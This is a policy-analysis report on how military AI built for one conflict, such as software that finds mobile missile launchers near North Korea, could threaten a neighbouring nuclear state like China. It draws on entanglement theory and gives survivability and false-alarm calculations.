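# When military AI built against one state threatens another state's nuclear deterrent

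## Second-strike forces, military AI and the three-state problem

Nuclear deterrence depends on a state's ability to strike back after a nuclear attack, so nuclear-armed states spend heavily on hiding, protecting and multiplying their weapons. Armed forces now use artificial intelligence (AI) to find hidden equipment, choose targets and break into computer networks. They usually build these tools for use against a particular enemy, but some could also work against a nuclear-armed state outside the dispute.

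Suppose a country fears North Korea's missiles, which travel on trucks, and trains software to find the trucks in satellite pictures. North Korea borders China, which also carries missiles on trucks. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) lists two Chinese missile brigades in the adjoining province of Jilin. One, near Jilin city, has the DF-31AG, a nuclear missile that can reach most of the continental United States. The other, at Tonghua, has the non-nuclear DF-17. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tonghua*, an older reference page, puts the launch sites there about 80 kilometres from the North Korean border. The nuclear brigade's base is roughly 250 kilometres farther north, but launchers leave their bases to train, and observers have seen nuclear-capable types around Tonghua. Software that can spot a launcher in a wooded valley on the Korean side might, with some retraining,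 spot one on the Chinese side, and China's planners have no way to inspect the software to find out whether it can.

The three-state problem involves a builder, an intended target and a third state. The builder develops or uses the AI tool, and the intended target is the state the tool is meant to be used against. The third state is a nuclear-armed state that is not the intended target but that the tool could endanger. How likely is the third state to see the tool as a threat to its ability to retaliate, and how could that fear lead to nuclear use that nobody intended?

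The example leaves a lot open, because Chinese launchers don't look exactly like North Korean ones, and finding a launcher does not mean being able to destroy it. China also worries more about the American forces aimed at China itself. A Chinese complaint about missile-hunting software is therefore evidence of a three-state problem only if the builder intended the software for use against a state other than China.

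### How a nuclear force survives

Nikita Lalwani, in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, defines a secure second strike as the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. The second-strike force is whatever a state expects to have left, and be able to use, after such an attack. Counterforce is an attack on an opponent's nuclear weapons and the systems that support them. In a summary published by Harvard's Belfer Center, the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press name hardening, concealment and redundancy as three defences against it. Each kind of weapon relies on a different mix of these.

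Silos, the reinforced shafts that hold one missile each, rely on hardness and number for protection. Attackers already know where they are, so AI search adds little. Private researchers found China's new silos in commercial satellite pictures. According to AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, destroying a silo takes almost a direct hit, ideally with a nuclear weapon. The Heritage Foundation (2026), a conservative American think tank, says US silos can survive anything short of multiple strikes by high-yield warheads. *Is the Hunt Back On?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, is much more pessimistic about Chinese silos. In its model, a strike by accurate American warheads would leave no Chinese silo intact today, and two or three missiles at most in 2035. The attacker would still have to use a warhead on each silo,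 though, and China is building about 350 new ones.

A mobile launcher, or transporter erector launcher (TEL), is a truck that carries, raises and fires a missile. It is easy to destroy and survives only because the attacker does not know where it is. In peacetime, China's launchers sit in garages at known garrisons. In a crisis, they would scatter to tunnels and launch sites in the mountains. In the CSIS model, very few launchers caught in garrison survive, but markedly more survive when the force is on high alert. To hit a scattered launcher, an attacker has to detect it, tell it from an ordinary lorry or a decoy, and track it until a weapon arrives. Among the five largest nuclear powers, only Russia and China use such trucks. These launchers are the weapons most exposed to improvements in search, and also the ones that most resemble the launchers of smaller missile powers.

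Submarines depend on silence. Britain keeps at least one missile submarine at sea at all times (Kristensen and Korda, 2026, *World nuclear forces*). China has six missile submarines, and they are noisy. In *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) cite an estimate that the first boats of their class were two orders of magnitude louder than the stealthiest Russian or American ones. They expect China to keep its submarines in a protected "bastion" close to home during a war. Even China's newest submarine-launched missile cannot reach the continental United States from the South China Sea.

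Bombers are soft targets on large, well-known airfields. They survive by dispersing to more bases or taking off before the attack arrives. The United States plans to raise the number of bases for its nuclear-capable bombers from three to five. China has one publicly known nuclear bomber unit, with perhaps 20 aircraft. Engineers have cut tunnels wide enough for the planes into a mountain near the unit's base.

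A state that doubts these protections can instead adopt launch on warning, which means firing when its sensors indicate an attack, before the attack lands. Russia and the United States both keep forces ready to do this. The posture reduces the need to hide missiles, but it requires a state to decide within minutes whether to fire, based on sensor data.

### Why command matters as much as missiles

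Nuclear command and control consists of the sensors, communications and procedures through which leaders learn of an attack and order nuclear use. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, lists the five functions US doctrine assigns to it. Force management covers the training, deployment and upkeep of the weapons. Planning prepares the options for using them. Situation monitoring gathers information on forces, possible targets and world events. Decision-making is the consultation over whether to use nuclear weapons, and force direction carries out the decision, including a decision to stop. Shanahan, a retired American general, counts over 100 separate systems behind these functions in the US Air Force alone.

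A second-strike force's warning sensors and communication links have to survive an attack along with its launchers, because crews that never receive an order will not retaliate. An attacker who blinds the sensors or cuts the links to the launch crews may disable more of the force than one who destroys launchers one at a time.

China stores nearly all its warheads apart from its missiles, and only the Central Military Commission, the country's top military body, can release them. Saalman (2026), in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, cites research suggesting that in a nuclear campaign orders would most likely go straight from the Commission to the launch units. Before a mobile missile can fire, special units must bring out its warhead, crews must fit it, and the formal order must get through, and each step needs working communications. The US Department of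 Defense believes that China might consider using nuclear weapons after a non-nuclear attack that threatened its nuclear forces or their command. Kristensen and colleagues report that Chinese officials have in the past said something similar in private about conventional attacks on those forces. China's public policy is still that it will never use nuclear weapons first.

Nuclear and conventional forces also share equipment. American early-warning satellites watch for both nuclear and conventional missiles. China's DF-26 missile can carry a nuclear or conventional warhead, and one brigade reportedly has both missions. Specialists call this overlap entanglement, a term they also use for non-nuclear threats to nuclear forces. Kristensen and Korda add a geographic form, in which nuclear and conventional units share a base or an area of operations. In the Korean example, the overlap crosses a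 border because one state's conventional war takes place next to another state's nuclear launchers.

### Nine arsenals

The larger a state's arsenal, the more weapons it can lose and still retaliate. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), a running tally since updated to the start of 2026, estimates the stockpiles as follows.

| State | Warheads in military stockpile | Of which deployed |
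|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4,400 | 1,796 |
| United States | 3,700 | 1,770 |
| China | 620 | 34 |
| France | 290 | 280 |
| United Kingdom | 225 | 120 |
| India | 190 | possibly a few |
| Pakistan | 170 | 0 |
| Israel | 90 | 0 |
| North Korea | 60 | 0 |

"Deployed" means on missiles or at bomber bases. Most governments publish almost nothing about their stockpiles, and the figures for India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea are especially uncertain.

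A state's warhead total is at best a rough guide to how much of its arsenal would survive a first strike. In *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk*, a 2025 paper for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer single out India, Pakistan and North Korea as more exposed because their forces are small and less varied. They expect large and diverse arsenals to stay fairly secure in the near term. Britain has only slightly more warheads than India, but it keeps them on submarines, which a program designed to find missile trucks cannot find.

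China is the hard case because it has the third-largest stockpile but, on some calculations, only a thin margin for retaliation. CSIS estimates that a US strike in the 2030s could leave it with at most 22 mobile launchers and fewer than 30 working warheads, even if the force had gone on high alert beforehand. Kristensen and colleagues are more confident in China's ability to retaliate. Because its launchers are in tunnels across a vast mountain region, they think no attacker could prevent all retaliation. Both views leave China with some weapons to fire, but neither settles whether a few dozen warheads would be enough against the missile defences that the United States hopes to build. The CSIS figure also assumes an all-out American strike planned against China, which is far larger than the spillover from a regional war and which CSIS itself regards as very difficult to carry out.

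### What AI adds

AI in this setting mostly means software that learns patterns from examples. Intelligence analysts use it mainly to sort data. For example, they label thousands of pictures of a vehicle, and the software learns what the pictures have in common, then flags likely matches in new images for a person to check. The computer-vision models of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme, work this way. Similar methods sort radio signals.

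Combining sources matters more than any single sensor, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a region has 100,000 large vehicles, of which 100 are missile launchers. Software searching camera images flags 95 of the launchers and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other vehicles. That produces 999 false alarms, so only about one flag in twelve is right. If analysts then check every flagged vehicle against a second, independent source with the same error rates, such as radio emissions, about 90 launchers and 10 false alarms remain, so about nine flags in ten are right. The calculation fails if the two sources' errors are not independent, and a good decoy is designed to fool the camera and the radio receiver together.

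In targeting, the software ranks what the sensors have found and matches each target with an available weapon. Chernavskikh and Palayer divide such decision-support systems by function: descriptive ones organise information, predictive ones estimate what will happen next, and prescriptive ones recommend a course of action. These systems are attractive for their speed, because a mobile launcher's reported position is out of date as soon as the launcher drives off. Every minute saved between sighting and strike therefore makes a mobile force less safe. Shanahan regards reliable tracking of mobile launchers or submarines as especially destabilising, even more so if a state combines it with automated decisions.

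In cyber operations, AI can help to find flaws in software, write code that exploits them and move through a network with less human guidance. The three-state problem arises here because states buy some of the same commercial hardware and software, so a technique that works against one country's military network may also work against another's. Chernavskikh and Palayer give an example in which an AI-assisted attack hits a space system that serves both conventional and nuclear forces, and the victim responds as if its deterrent were under attack.

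These tools can fail in conditions missing from their training data, and users under time pressure tend to accept their output without checking it. Even with the tools, the state that builds them needs large numbers of suitable weapons within range to destroy hardened and scattered targets. If it is equipped for a regional war, it may not have them.

A state could keep AI out of its own nuclear command entirely and still alarm a neighbour with AI that can find missile-carrying trucks. Shanahan saw no evidence in 2025 that any state intended to build AI directly into its nuclear command systems or formal decisions, and Kristensen and Korda assume that AI's role in nuclear command is mainly in support tasks such as maintenance and training.

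### Three kinds of escalation

Writers on nuclear risk distinguish three ways a conventional war can turn nuclear, which Chernavskikh and Palayer define by what the acting state intended. Escalation is deliberate when a state intends it, for example when a leader who believes a disarming attack is about to begin chooses to fire first. Accidental escalation follows from mistaken or unauthorised actions, such as when software mislabels a Chinese launcher as North Korean and a crew relying on that label destroys it.

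Inadvertent escalation falls between these. A state acts on purpose and everything works as planned, but the act crosses a threshold that the state did not know about or had misjudged. In the Korean example, the builder sends drones along the border to hunt North Korean launchers and jams the radars that might see them. China's commanders lose some of their warning coverage while foreign aircraft hunting for missile launchers fly within reach of China's own. They might disperse their launchers and bring out the warheads, and the builder's sensors would detect this too.

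Whether escalation counts as deliberate or inadvertent depends on whose act one is describing. If China then fired, its order would be deliberate, while the drone flights that led to it would count as inadvertent escalation by the builder. A builder at war with North Korea will at least have studied what might provoke North Korea, but it has much less reason to have studied what might provoke China.

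## Theories of entanglement and how they extend to a third state

The theory of inadvertent escalation dates from the Cold War and concerns two states at war with each other. In *Inadvertent Escalation* (1991), the political scientist Barry Posen argued that a conventional campaign can wear down an enemy's nuclear forces even if no one orders an attack on them. Bombers hit radars, airfields and communication sites because the enemy's conventional forces use them, but its nuclear forces may use them too. The enemy's leaders see their ability to retaliate shrinking and cannot be sure the damage is unintended. *Are Dual-Capable Weapon Systems Destabilizing?* (Kroenig and Massa, 2021) quotes Posen's view that the leaders might respond with anything from a limited, demonstrative nuclear strike to "full-scale counterforce exchanges".

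The same problem arises at sea. Acton, Li and Zhao (2018) point out in *Reducing the Risks From Nuclear Entanglement* that when a navy hunts an enemy's attack submarines in wartime, the enemy may be unable to tell whether the navy is targeting those submarines or the ones that carry nuclear missiles. They expect uncrewed underwater vehicles to make this worse, because a navy can use them more aggressively without risking a crew.

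Johnson (2021), in *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines*, takes three causes of inadvertent escalation from Posen. The first is the security dilemma, in which the steps a state takes to defend itself make others less secure. The second is the fog of war, the confusion in which commanders act on late or wrong information. The third is offensive doctrine, meaning war plans that favour attack.

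### Acton's mechanisms

James Acton's *Escalation Through Entanglement* (2018) shifted attention from the weapons to the sensors and communications that support them. Many of these are now dual-use, serving both conventional and nuclear operations, and some are in orbit or far from any likely battlefield. An attack on them can weaken a state's nuclear command even if its missiles and submarines are untouched. Acton argued that this could cause escalation through crisis instability, which earlier writers had described, or through two mechanisms he identified himself: misinterpreted warning and the damage-limitation window.

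Crisis instability begins when a state fears for its nuclear forces. In one case that Acton, Li and Zhao describe, the United States attacks a Russian early-warning radar because the radar also tracks American satellites and could help Russia shoot at them. Russian commanders cannot rule out that their missiles are next. They send mobile missiles out of their bases, put bombers on alert or threaten nuclear use to make the attacks stop. Washington interprets these steps as a sign that Russia is about to use nuclear weapons first. If the United States attacked Russia's warning satellites, Moscow might even begin the launch sequence for its long-range missiles, so it could fire at very short notice if its ground radars were lost or detected an incoming strike.

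Misinterpreted warning can affect a state even when it has full confidence in its own forces. American early-warning satellites detect both conventional and nuclear missiles, and alert the defences that try to shoot them down. If China were firing conventional missiles at American bases in Asia, it might attack these satellites to help more of its missiles get through. Washington may see this as an attempt to disable the defences that protect American cities against a limited nuclear strike, and wrongly conclude that a nuclear attack is coming. Acton judged that China and Russia would have strong incentives to attack American warning systems in a conventional war, and that even limited strikes could undermine the United States' ability to monitor a nuclear attack.

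The damage-limitation window can cause escalation even if Washington understands exactly why China attacked the satellites. American nuclear strategy includes plans to destroy enemy nuclear weapons before the enemy can fire them and to shoot down some of the rest. Finding mobile missiles for this purpose takes very good sensors and communications. If the United States is losing these, its leaders may fear that the option will be gone by the time the war turns nuclear, and that they must act now. They might bomb anti-satellite weapons deeper inside China than before, or make nuclear threats. In its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States had already threatened nuclear use in response to attacks on command and warning systems. Acton wrote in a preface added after publication that he does not think damage limitation would work, because the United States cannot deprive China or Russia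 of the ability to retaliate. He fears that leaders would hold on to the option anyway, partly because they might not realize how ineffective it was.

Acton (2019) calls these strikes on shared systems "incidental attacks" in a later essay, *For Better or for Worse*. He adds that the United States cut back-up systems after the Cold War to save money, which makes each remaining satellite or transmitter more important. He thinks it highly likely that any two nuclear-armed states at war would face similar risks, but he had researched only the United States, Russia and China.

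Caitlin Talmadge's *Would China Go Nuclear?* (2017) considers a conventional war between China and the United States. In the passages that Kroenig and Massa quote, she argues that Chinese leaders could reasonably come to believe that American conventional strikes were an attempt to destroy their nuclear force, and that leaders in such a position might see limited nuclear use as their "least bad option". Her argument gives reason to expect that China would fear for its forces while under attack, but because China is the intended target in her scenario, it leaves open how China would react to a war in a neighboring country.

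### What AI changes

Johnson holds that a new technology affects the risk of escalation mainly by changing leaders' expectations of how each side would perform in battle. On this view, launcher-finding software could alarm a neighbour that believes in it even if it barely works, while excellent software could alarm nobody if it stayed secret. Johnson also applies an older idea, the capability/vulnerability paradox, to AI. Armed forces that come to rely on digital information fight better, but an enemy can deprive them of it, which gives both sides a reason to strike first.

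In their SIPRI paper, Chernavskikh and Palayer also stress perception. They expect AI to add most to the dangers of entanglement when its user or the user's adversary believes that an attack has become more likely to succeed. The user may become more willing to attack nuclear forces, and the adversary may feel pressure to act first. They also note that software can predict where a ballistic missile will land, because physics governs its path, but may fail to infer an opponent's intentions from its actions. They consider wars with several theatres and participants especially prone to misreading, and a third state is most likely to be nearby in such wars.

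Nearly all of this work deals with pairs of states. Johnson discusses the United States and China, India and Pakistan, and the United States and Russia.

### From two states to three

Linton Brooks and Mira Rapp-Hooper named the three-state version the "security trilemma" in their chapter on American deterrence and reassurance in the Pacific in *Strategic Asia 2013-14*. In a trilemma, the steps a state takes to protect itself against one rival make a third state less secure, even if the first state never had the third in mind. According to *Managing New Threats to Nuclear Stability*, the Council on Foreign Relations' summary of a report by Gregory Koblentz, this matters more now than it did in the Cold War because most nuclear-armed states face several potential adversaries, so a change in one state's nuclear policy can have a "cascading effect" on the others.

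*The Strategic Chain* (Einhorn and Sidhu, 2017) traces one such cascade through four countries. Pakistan arms in response to India, India in response to Pakistan and China, and China in response to India and the United States. Restraint at one end of the chain therefore depends on restraint at the other. India is reluctant to accept limits in a deal with Pakistan if they would also constrain it against China, and China may resist limits while the United States keeps developing the capabilities that worry it.

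The chain contains at least one clear trilemma. India builds weapons with China in mind, but many of them can also reach Pakistan, which has to plan for them. The other links are mostly ordinary rivalries in which each state arms against a country that it believes is arming against it. Einhorn and Sidhu present the links between the four countries as a neglected reason for their lack of restraint, alongside others such as old conflicts, mistrust and domestic pressure.

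Other writers have since looked beyond pairs of states. Santoro (2021), in *US-China Nuclear Relations*, studies the two countries through triangles with Russia, with North Korea and Iran, with American allies and with South Asia. In the Texas National Security Review's *Strategic Stability in a Rapidly Changing World* (2026), Harold Trinkunas argues that assumptions drawn from the American-Soviet relationship no longer hold when more states have nuclear weapons and more have access to AI. Both works address the nuclear order as a whole, however, and do not trace how a tool built for one war would alarm a particular state outside it.

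Acton's mechanisms help with that, but some extend to a third state better than others. Crisis instability extends well, because a third state can fear for its forces even if the builder says it is fighting someone else. Misinterpreted warning requires an attack on something the third state relies on. A builder normally has no wish to attack a third state's satellites, though it might if that state were passing their data to the intended target. The damage-limitation window exists only for a state that plans to destroy enemy nuclear weapons during a war. The United States has such plans. China has a much smaller force and a policy of never using nuclear weapons first, so the mechanism hardly applies to it.

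Acton, Li and Zhao come close to the three-state problem when they propose that Russia and the United States notify each other before massing ships or aircraft that carry cruise missiles within range of the other's strategic sites. Without notice, they argue, a deployment "targeted at a third country" might cause escalation between the two. For example, an American fleet that gathers to strike Iran may also come within range of targets in southern Russia. Software poses a harder version of this problem than a fleet, which is visible and whose destination Washington can explain.

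### Four questions to ask of a tool

Many tools are unlikely to create a trilemma. The likelihood depends on whether the tool reaches the third state's forces, how easily the builder could redirect it, whether the third state can tell if the builder has done so, and how many weapons the third state can lose and still have a credible deterrent.

Which states a military AI system can threaten depends on its sensors and weapons as well as its software. A program that sorts satellite pictures can cover any area the satellites photograph, which may be most of the world. But the drone or missile that acts on the results has a limited range, and a state whose launchers are outside that range has little to fear in the short term.

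Redirecting a physical system is slow. A builder that wants a radar to cover a different country may have to move it, turn it or build another. Copying a program costs almost nothing, but the copy may perform badly on terrain and targets missing from its training data.

In the invented region with 100 missile launchers among 100,000 large vehicles, about one flag in twelve was right. Suppose the numbers of launchers and other vehicles are the same across the border, but the launchers have a different shape and park under different trees. The software now finds 60 per cent of them, down from 95, and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other vehicles, up from 1. That gives 60 correct flags and 4,995 false ones, so only about one in 84 is right. Checking every flag against a second, independent source with the same error rates would leave 36 launchers and about 250 false alarms, compared with about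 90 launchers and 10 false alarms in the original region.

To recover the lost accuracy, the builder needs labelled pictures of the third state's launchers in different seasons, under camouflage and beside decoys, and a way to check the software's answers. The conversions that take the least work may also add the least capability. The United States has watched China's missile force for decades and may already have much of this material. If so, it could convert a Korean tool with little work, but the tool would add little to what it could already do against China. A smaller ally of the United States would probably have less data on Chinese launchers, so its conversion would take more work, but it would gain a capability it had lacked.

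The third state has to judge all this from outside. It can photograph a radar, see which way it faces and estimate its range from its size and power. It can count interceptor launchers and watch flight tests. It can observe almost nothing about software. Two drones that look identical may carry different versions of a program, and an update can replace one version with the other in minutes. The builder may not know how well its software would work against the third state's launchers until it has tried. It also cannot easily prove that the software would fail. If it let foreign inspectors test the program, they would learn how to fool it, and their findings would hold only until the next update.

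Theorists of the security dilemma ask whether an outsider can tell an offensive weapon from a defensive one. In a trilemma, the outsider also needs to know which state the weapon is meant for, and if the weapon is software, the builder's assurance may be its only evidence. The outsider can still put an upper limit on the danger by counting the drones, satellites and missiles the builder has within range, because if those are few, even perfect software could not disarm the outsider.

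The margin for loss is hard to judge from the number of launchers alone, because an attacker may use a single program to search for all of them. Suppose a state has 20 launchers and an attacker has an independent one-in-ten chance of finding each. The state should expect to lose two and has almost no chance of losing all 20. Now suppose the attacker's software has a one-in-ten chance of working against that type of launcher, and finds all 20 if it works. The average loss is still two, but the state now has a one-in-ten chance of losing everything. The example exaggerates, since no software finds everything and the attacker still needs a weapon for each launcher. But it shows why buying more launchers of the same type may not reassure a worried state, while adding a submarine or a different kind of missile might.

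### Peacetime, crisis and war

A third state that suspects such a tool can respond in peacetime by building more weapons, moving towards launch on warning, or authorising lower commanders to fire if they lose contact with the leadership. Chernavskikh and Palayer expect AI-enabled weapons to push states to build larger and more varied forces and to widen the conditions under which they would use them. China's record shows how this can happen. According to a paper by the analyst Zhao Tong in Einhorn and Sidhu's volume, some Chinese experts say their country long relied on "uncertain retaliation", meaning that it had too few weapons to be sure of striking back but enough to leave an attacker in doubt. American missile defences and long-range conventional weapons helped persuade China to seek a more certain ability to retaliate. Some Chinese scholars also called for launch on warning or for conditions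 on the no-first-use pledge, but the government rejected these proposals at the time.

Those pressures came mostly from weapons that China believed the United States might use against it. They are good evidence of how a worried nuclear state behaves, but weaker evidence that a tool meant for North Korea would worry China enough to make it behave the same way.

Each of these responses protects a state's ability to retaliate but creates a risk. A state that launches on warning can fire because of a false alarm. Acton thought China more likely to adopt this posture temporarily during a crisis than to maintain it every day, which would mean using it for the first time when tension was already high. Delegating launch authority protects a force against the loss of its leaders but increases the chance of an unauthorised launch. China seems unlikely to delegate, since its leaders do not trust lower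 commanders with such decisions and so keep tight control of warheads. Arsenal growth is slower and less dramatic, but it can spread along the strategic chain. If China adds launchers because of a tool built for use against North Korea, India may respond to China and Pakistan to India.

In a crisis, the builder may misread the third state's precautions. If the builder's drones and strike aircraft gather nearby, the third state may disperse its mobile missiles, as China might in the Korean example. Acton, Li and Zhao warn that even in a war between the United States and China, when American analysts would be watching for dispersal, Washington could mistake it for preparation to use nuclear weapons. A builder focused on a different enemy may also conclude that the third state is about to join the war on that enemy's side. And if the dispersed launchers use roads that the builder's software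 is scanning, the software may label some of them as the intended target's.

China stores warheads apart from missiles, which slows this sequence and gives diplomats time to explain. Any movement of warheads out of storage would therefore look far more serious than a routine exercise.

The wartime pathway begins with the loss of a shared sensor or network. Two countries may lease capacity on the same communications satellite, use the same data link or exchange radar information. If the builder disables the shared system to weaken its intended target, the third state loses part of its own warning or command. This extends Acton's idea of an incidental attack to a bystander. If the third state has adopted launch on warning, it must decide with less information whether an attack is under way. It may not know who disabled the system, and the builder may be unaware of the effect on the third state.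 How much this pathway matters depends on how often nuclear-armed states rely on equipment that a neighbour's enemy would want to attack, which remains an open question.

### Would leaders choose nuclear use?

Kroenig and Massa reject the idea that entanglement pushes leaders to nuclear use. They think most versions of the theory rest on "use it or lose it", the claim that a state will fire its nuclear weapons rather than let an enemy destroy them. In their view this is a false dilemma, because a frightened leader can also negotiate, give in, retaliate with conventional weapons or move the nuclear force to safety. Firing first at a country that can retaliate is almost always worse, because it invites the attack the leader hoped to avoid. A small nuclear strike meant as a warning would not help either, because it works by threatening further strikes, and a state with a vulnerable arsenal cannot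 make that threat convincingly.

They add a practical objection. A state that detected a bomber 100 kilometres away, approaching at 1,000 kilometres an hour, would have six minutes to identify it, inform its leaders, reach a decision, send the order and launch. Many American aircraft are stealthy, so the state may get no warning at all.

The historical record gives Kroenig and Massa some support. During the Korean War, Soviet pilots fought American bombers of types that could carry nuclear weapons, and Moscow did not respond with nuclear escalation. India used its nuclear-capable Mirage aircraft against Pakistani forces in 1999 and in another bombing raid in 2019. In 1991 an American-led coalition shattered Iraq's command network, and Saddam Hussein still did not use his chemical weapons. Kroenig and Massa acknowledge that Iraq is an imperfect comparison because it had no nuclear weapons,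 that nuclear powers have never fought a large war with each other, and that in none of their cases could dual-use weapons plausibly have disarmed the other side. The record is therefore good evidence that leaders do not panic when they see a nuclear-capable bomber, but much weaker evidence about how they would act if they believed they were losing their deterrent.

Bahney and Péczeli accept much of this in *The Role of Nuclear-Conventional Intermingling on State Decision-making*, written for a study supporting US Strategic Command. They agree that major powers have used dual-capable weapons for decades without nuclear escalation. They think the danger lies in threats to shared command and warning systems, which all three major powers' doctrines treat as targets in a conventional war. They expect attacks on these systems to come early, because a cyber or anti-satellite operation can be reversible,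 cause no deaths and stay hidden from other countries. That secrecy would make things worse for a third state whose own link has just failed.

Kroenig and Massa also argue that entanglement can make war safer, since an attacker who knows that a target has a nuclear role may leave it alone. Because this depends on the attacker's knowledge, it offers less protection when the nuclear role belongs to a country that the attacker is not fighting and whose use of the system it has never studied.

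Kroenig and Massa's objection to the risk of deliberate nuclear use is stronger with three states than with two. The third state is not under attack, it can ask the builder what is going on, and firing first would bring it into a nuclear war. The objection applies much less to escalation that begins with an alert. Kroenig and Massa call it plausible that alerts and delegated launch authority could increase the risk of a nuclear accident, and they think this may deserve further study. The better options they list for a frightened leader include sending submarines to sea, putting nuclear-armed bombers on alert, activating mobile missiles and making veiled nuclear threats. A third state that took this advice would be choosing sensibly, but the builder would then have to interpret its alert in the middle of another war.

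## Calculations of how many weapons would survive

How dangerous a military AI tool is to a third state depends on how many nuclear weapons that state would still have after an attack. Researchers outside government estimate this with exchange models, which use public figures on two nuclear forces to calculate how much of one would survive a first strike by the other. These models assume the two states are enemies, so they don't directly describe a bystander to a regional war. But they break a strike into steps, which lets an analyst ask whether AI would improve each step and whether an improvement designed for use against a small country would also work against its large neighbour.

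### From launchers to surviving warheads

A model of a mobile force starts with the number of launchers and the probability, p, that the attacker destroys each one. To destroy a launcher, the attacker needs a sensor pointed at the right place, software or an analyst that recognises the launcher, a track that holds until a weapon arrives, and a weapon that works. If each of these four steps succeeds 95 per cent of the time, p is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.81, and about 19 of 100 launchers would survive on average. Software that recognised every launcher would raise p only to about 0.86, leaving about 14. The modeller then multiplies the number of surviving launchers by the number of warheads on each missile and by the share likely to work, and subtracts the warheads that missile defences might stop.

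The chance that no launcher survives matters most to both sides, but the average number of survivors does not show it. If the attacker destroys each of 100 launchers independently with probability p, the expected number of survivors is 100(1 − p), and the chance that none survives is p¹⁰⁰. With 20 launchers, that chance is p²⁰.

| Chance of destroying each launcher (p) | Expected survivors out of 100 | Chance that none of 100 survives | Chance that none of 20 survives |
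|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 10 | 0.003% | 12% |
| 0.97 | 3 | 5% | 54% |
| 0.99 | 1 | 37% | 82% |

An attacker who destroys nine launchers in ten on average has about one chance in 38,000 of destroying all 100. For a 90 per cent chance of destroying them all, it would need a p of about 0.999. The value of a better search tool therefore depends on how good the attacker already is. Raising p from 0.80 to 0.82 destroys two more launchers on average, but the chance of complete disarmament stays practically zero. Raising it from 0.97 to 0.99 also destroys two more, but increases that chance from 5 to 37 per cent. A state that believes it is near the bottom of the table has reason to worry about small improvements, and a state with 20 launchers reaches that position at a much lower p than one with 100.

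These figures change a great deal when failures are linked, as they can be when one program hunts all the launchers. Suppose the attacker's software is equally likely to work well against this type of launcher, with a p of 0.99, or less well, with a p of 0.81. The average p is still 0.90, but the chance that none of the 100 launchers survives is now about 18 per cent, several thousand times higher than in the independent case. The attacker also runs a much bigger risk of doing badly, because half the time about 19 launchers will survive, and it may not know beforehand how well its software will work.

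That doubt can deter by itself. Wu Riqiang of Renmin University in Beijing writes in *Certainty of Uncertainty* that China's deterrent relies on it. Wu calls it "first strike uncertainty" and says the other side must never feel confident of a completely successful disarming strike, and must be uncertain enough to be deterred. The same 18 per cent chance of success can alarm the attacker, because the strike will probably fail, and the defender, because it might succeed.

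### False alarms

In the earlier example of 100 launchers among 100,000 vehicles, false alarms far outnumbered correct flags. The same would happen with a much better detector in a larger region. A detector that catches 99 per cent of 100 launchers and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of a million other vehicles produces 99 correct flags and about 1,000 false ones, so about one flag in eleven is correct. Firing ten nuclear warheads at every flagged vehicle would take about 11,000 warheads, roughly three times the American stockpile.

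In *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, Fetter and Sankaran (2024) give a worse result for the attacker, writing that a detector with an error rate of just 0.01 per cent could produce about 100 false targets for every true one. That implies about a million other vehicles for each launcher, a hundred times as many as in the example above. The two results differ because of the number of other vehicles, so narrowing the search area, for example by learning which valleys a brigade uses, may help the attacker as much as better software does.

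Checking every flag against a second, independent sensor with the same error rates would again cut the false alarms, to one, but two launchers would escape. If the attacker instead struck everything that either sensor flagged, it would hit practically every launcher, but also 2,000 other vehicles. A third independent sensor would remove most of this trade-off. If the attacker struck only what at least two of the three sensors flagged, it would hit all 100 launchers in most cases and only about three other vehicles.

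The best argument for taking AI seriously as a threat to mobile missiles is that it could match millions of reports from different sensors, which people can't do fast enough. But no number of sensors will find launchers parked in tunnels, and good decoys can fool several sensors at once. In the two-sensor case, if the defender builds 300 dummies that pass for launchers on both sensors, the attacker ends up with 98 launchers and about 295 wrong targets, so only about one target in four is real.

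### Hitting a launcher that can move

Even if an attacker locates a mobile missile launcher exactly, the launcher can move before a weapon arrives. Fetter and Sankaran put the flight time of long-range ballistic missiles at 20 to 40 minutes, and cruise missiles would take hours to reach nuclear sites deep inside Russia or China. The attacker can use a barrage of nuclear warheads to cover everywhere the launcher might have gone. Fetter and Sankaran estimate that this takes from several to a dozen warheads per launcher if it is confined to one road, and at least several dozen if it can use several roads or drive off-road.

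A hypothetical example shows where those figures come from and how AI could change them. Suppose a launcher drives at 60 kilometres an hour, and one warhead destroys any launcher within 3 kilometres. The attacker takes 30 minutes to turn satellite data into a firing order, and its missile takes another 30 minutes to arrive. By then the launcher could be anywhere on 120 kilometres of road, 60 in each direction, so the attacker needs 20 warheads. If roads lead off in all directions, the area to cover is a circle with a radius of 60 kilometres, and the attacker needs about 400. Software that turned the data into an order instantly would cut these numbers to 10 for the single road and 100 for the circle, but it could not shorten the missile's flight.

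The attacker could instead send the missile new coordinates in flight. Fetter and Sankaran explain that the United States has not equipped its nuclear missiles to receive information after launch, because an enemy might interfere with the signal or divert the warhead. Today's ballistic missile warheads also cannot steer once the missile has released them, about ten minutes after launch. Aircraft or drones waiting overhead would solve the problem, but they would have to survive there.

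### What the models say about China

The best-known public model of China's nuclear force is in *Living with Uncertainty* (Wu 2020), which uses it to assess China's ability to retaliate against the Soviet Union in 1984 and against the United States in 2000 and 2010. The model uses a simplified nuclear exchange to estimate what China would have left after a first strike. Wu found that China's ability to retaliate "has been and remains far from assured", and concluded that China sets a very low bar for effective deterrence. All three dates are before armed forces began to use modern image recognition, so China's force was already exposed, and China apparently tolerated this, before AI played any part.

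An earlier study of one missile reached a similar view using a different method. In *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, Li (2007) examined whether a then-proposed American radar satellite system could follow China's DF-31 launchers. Li concluded that the American arsenal was so large that the launchers' survival was not guaranteed, but doubted that the radar could track them persistently if China took simple countermeasures.

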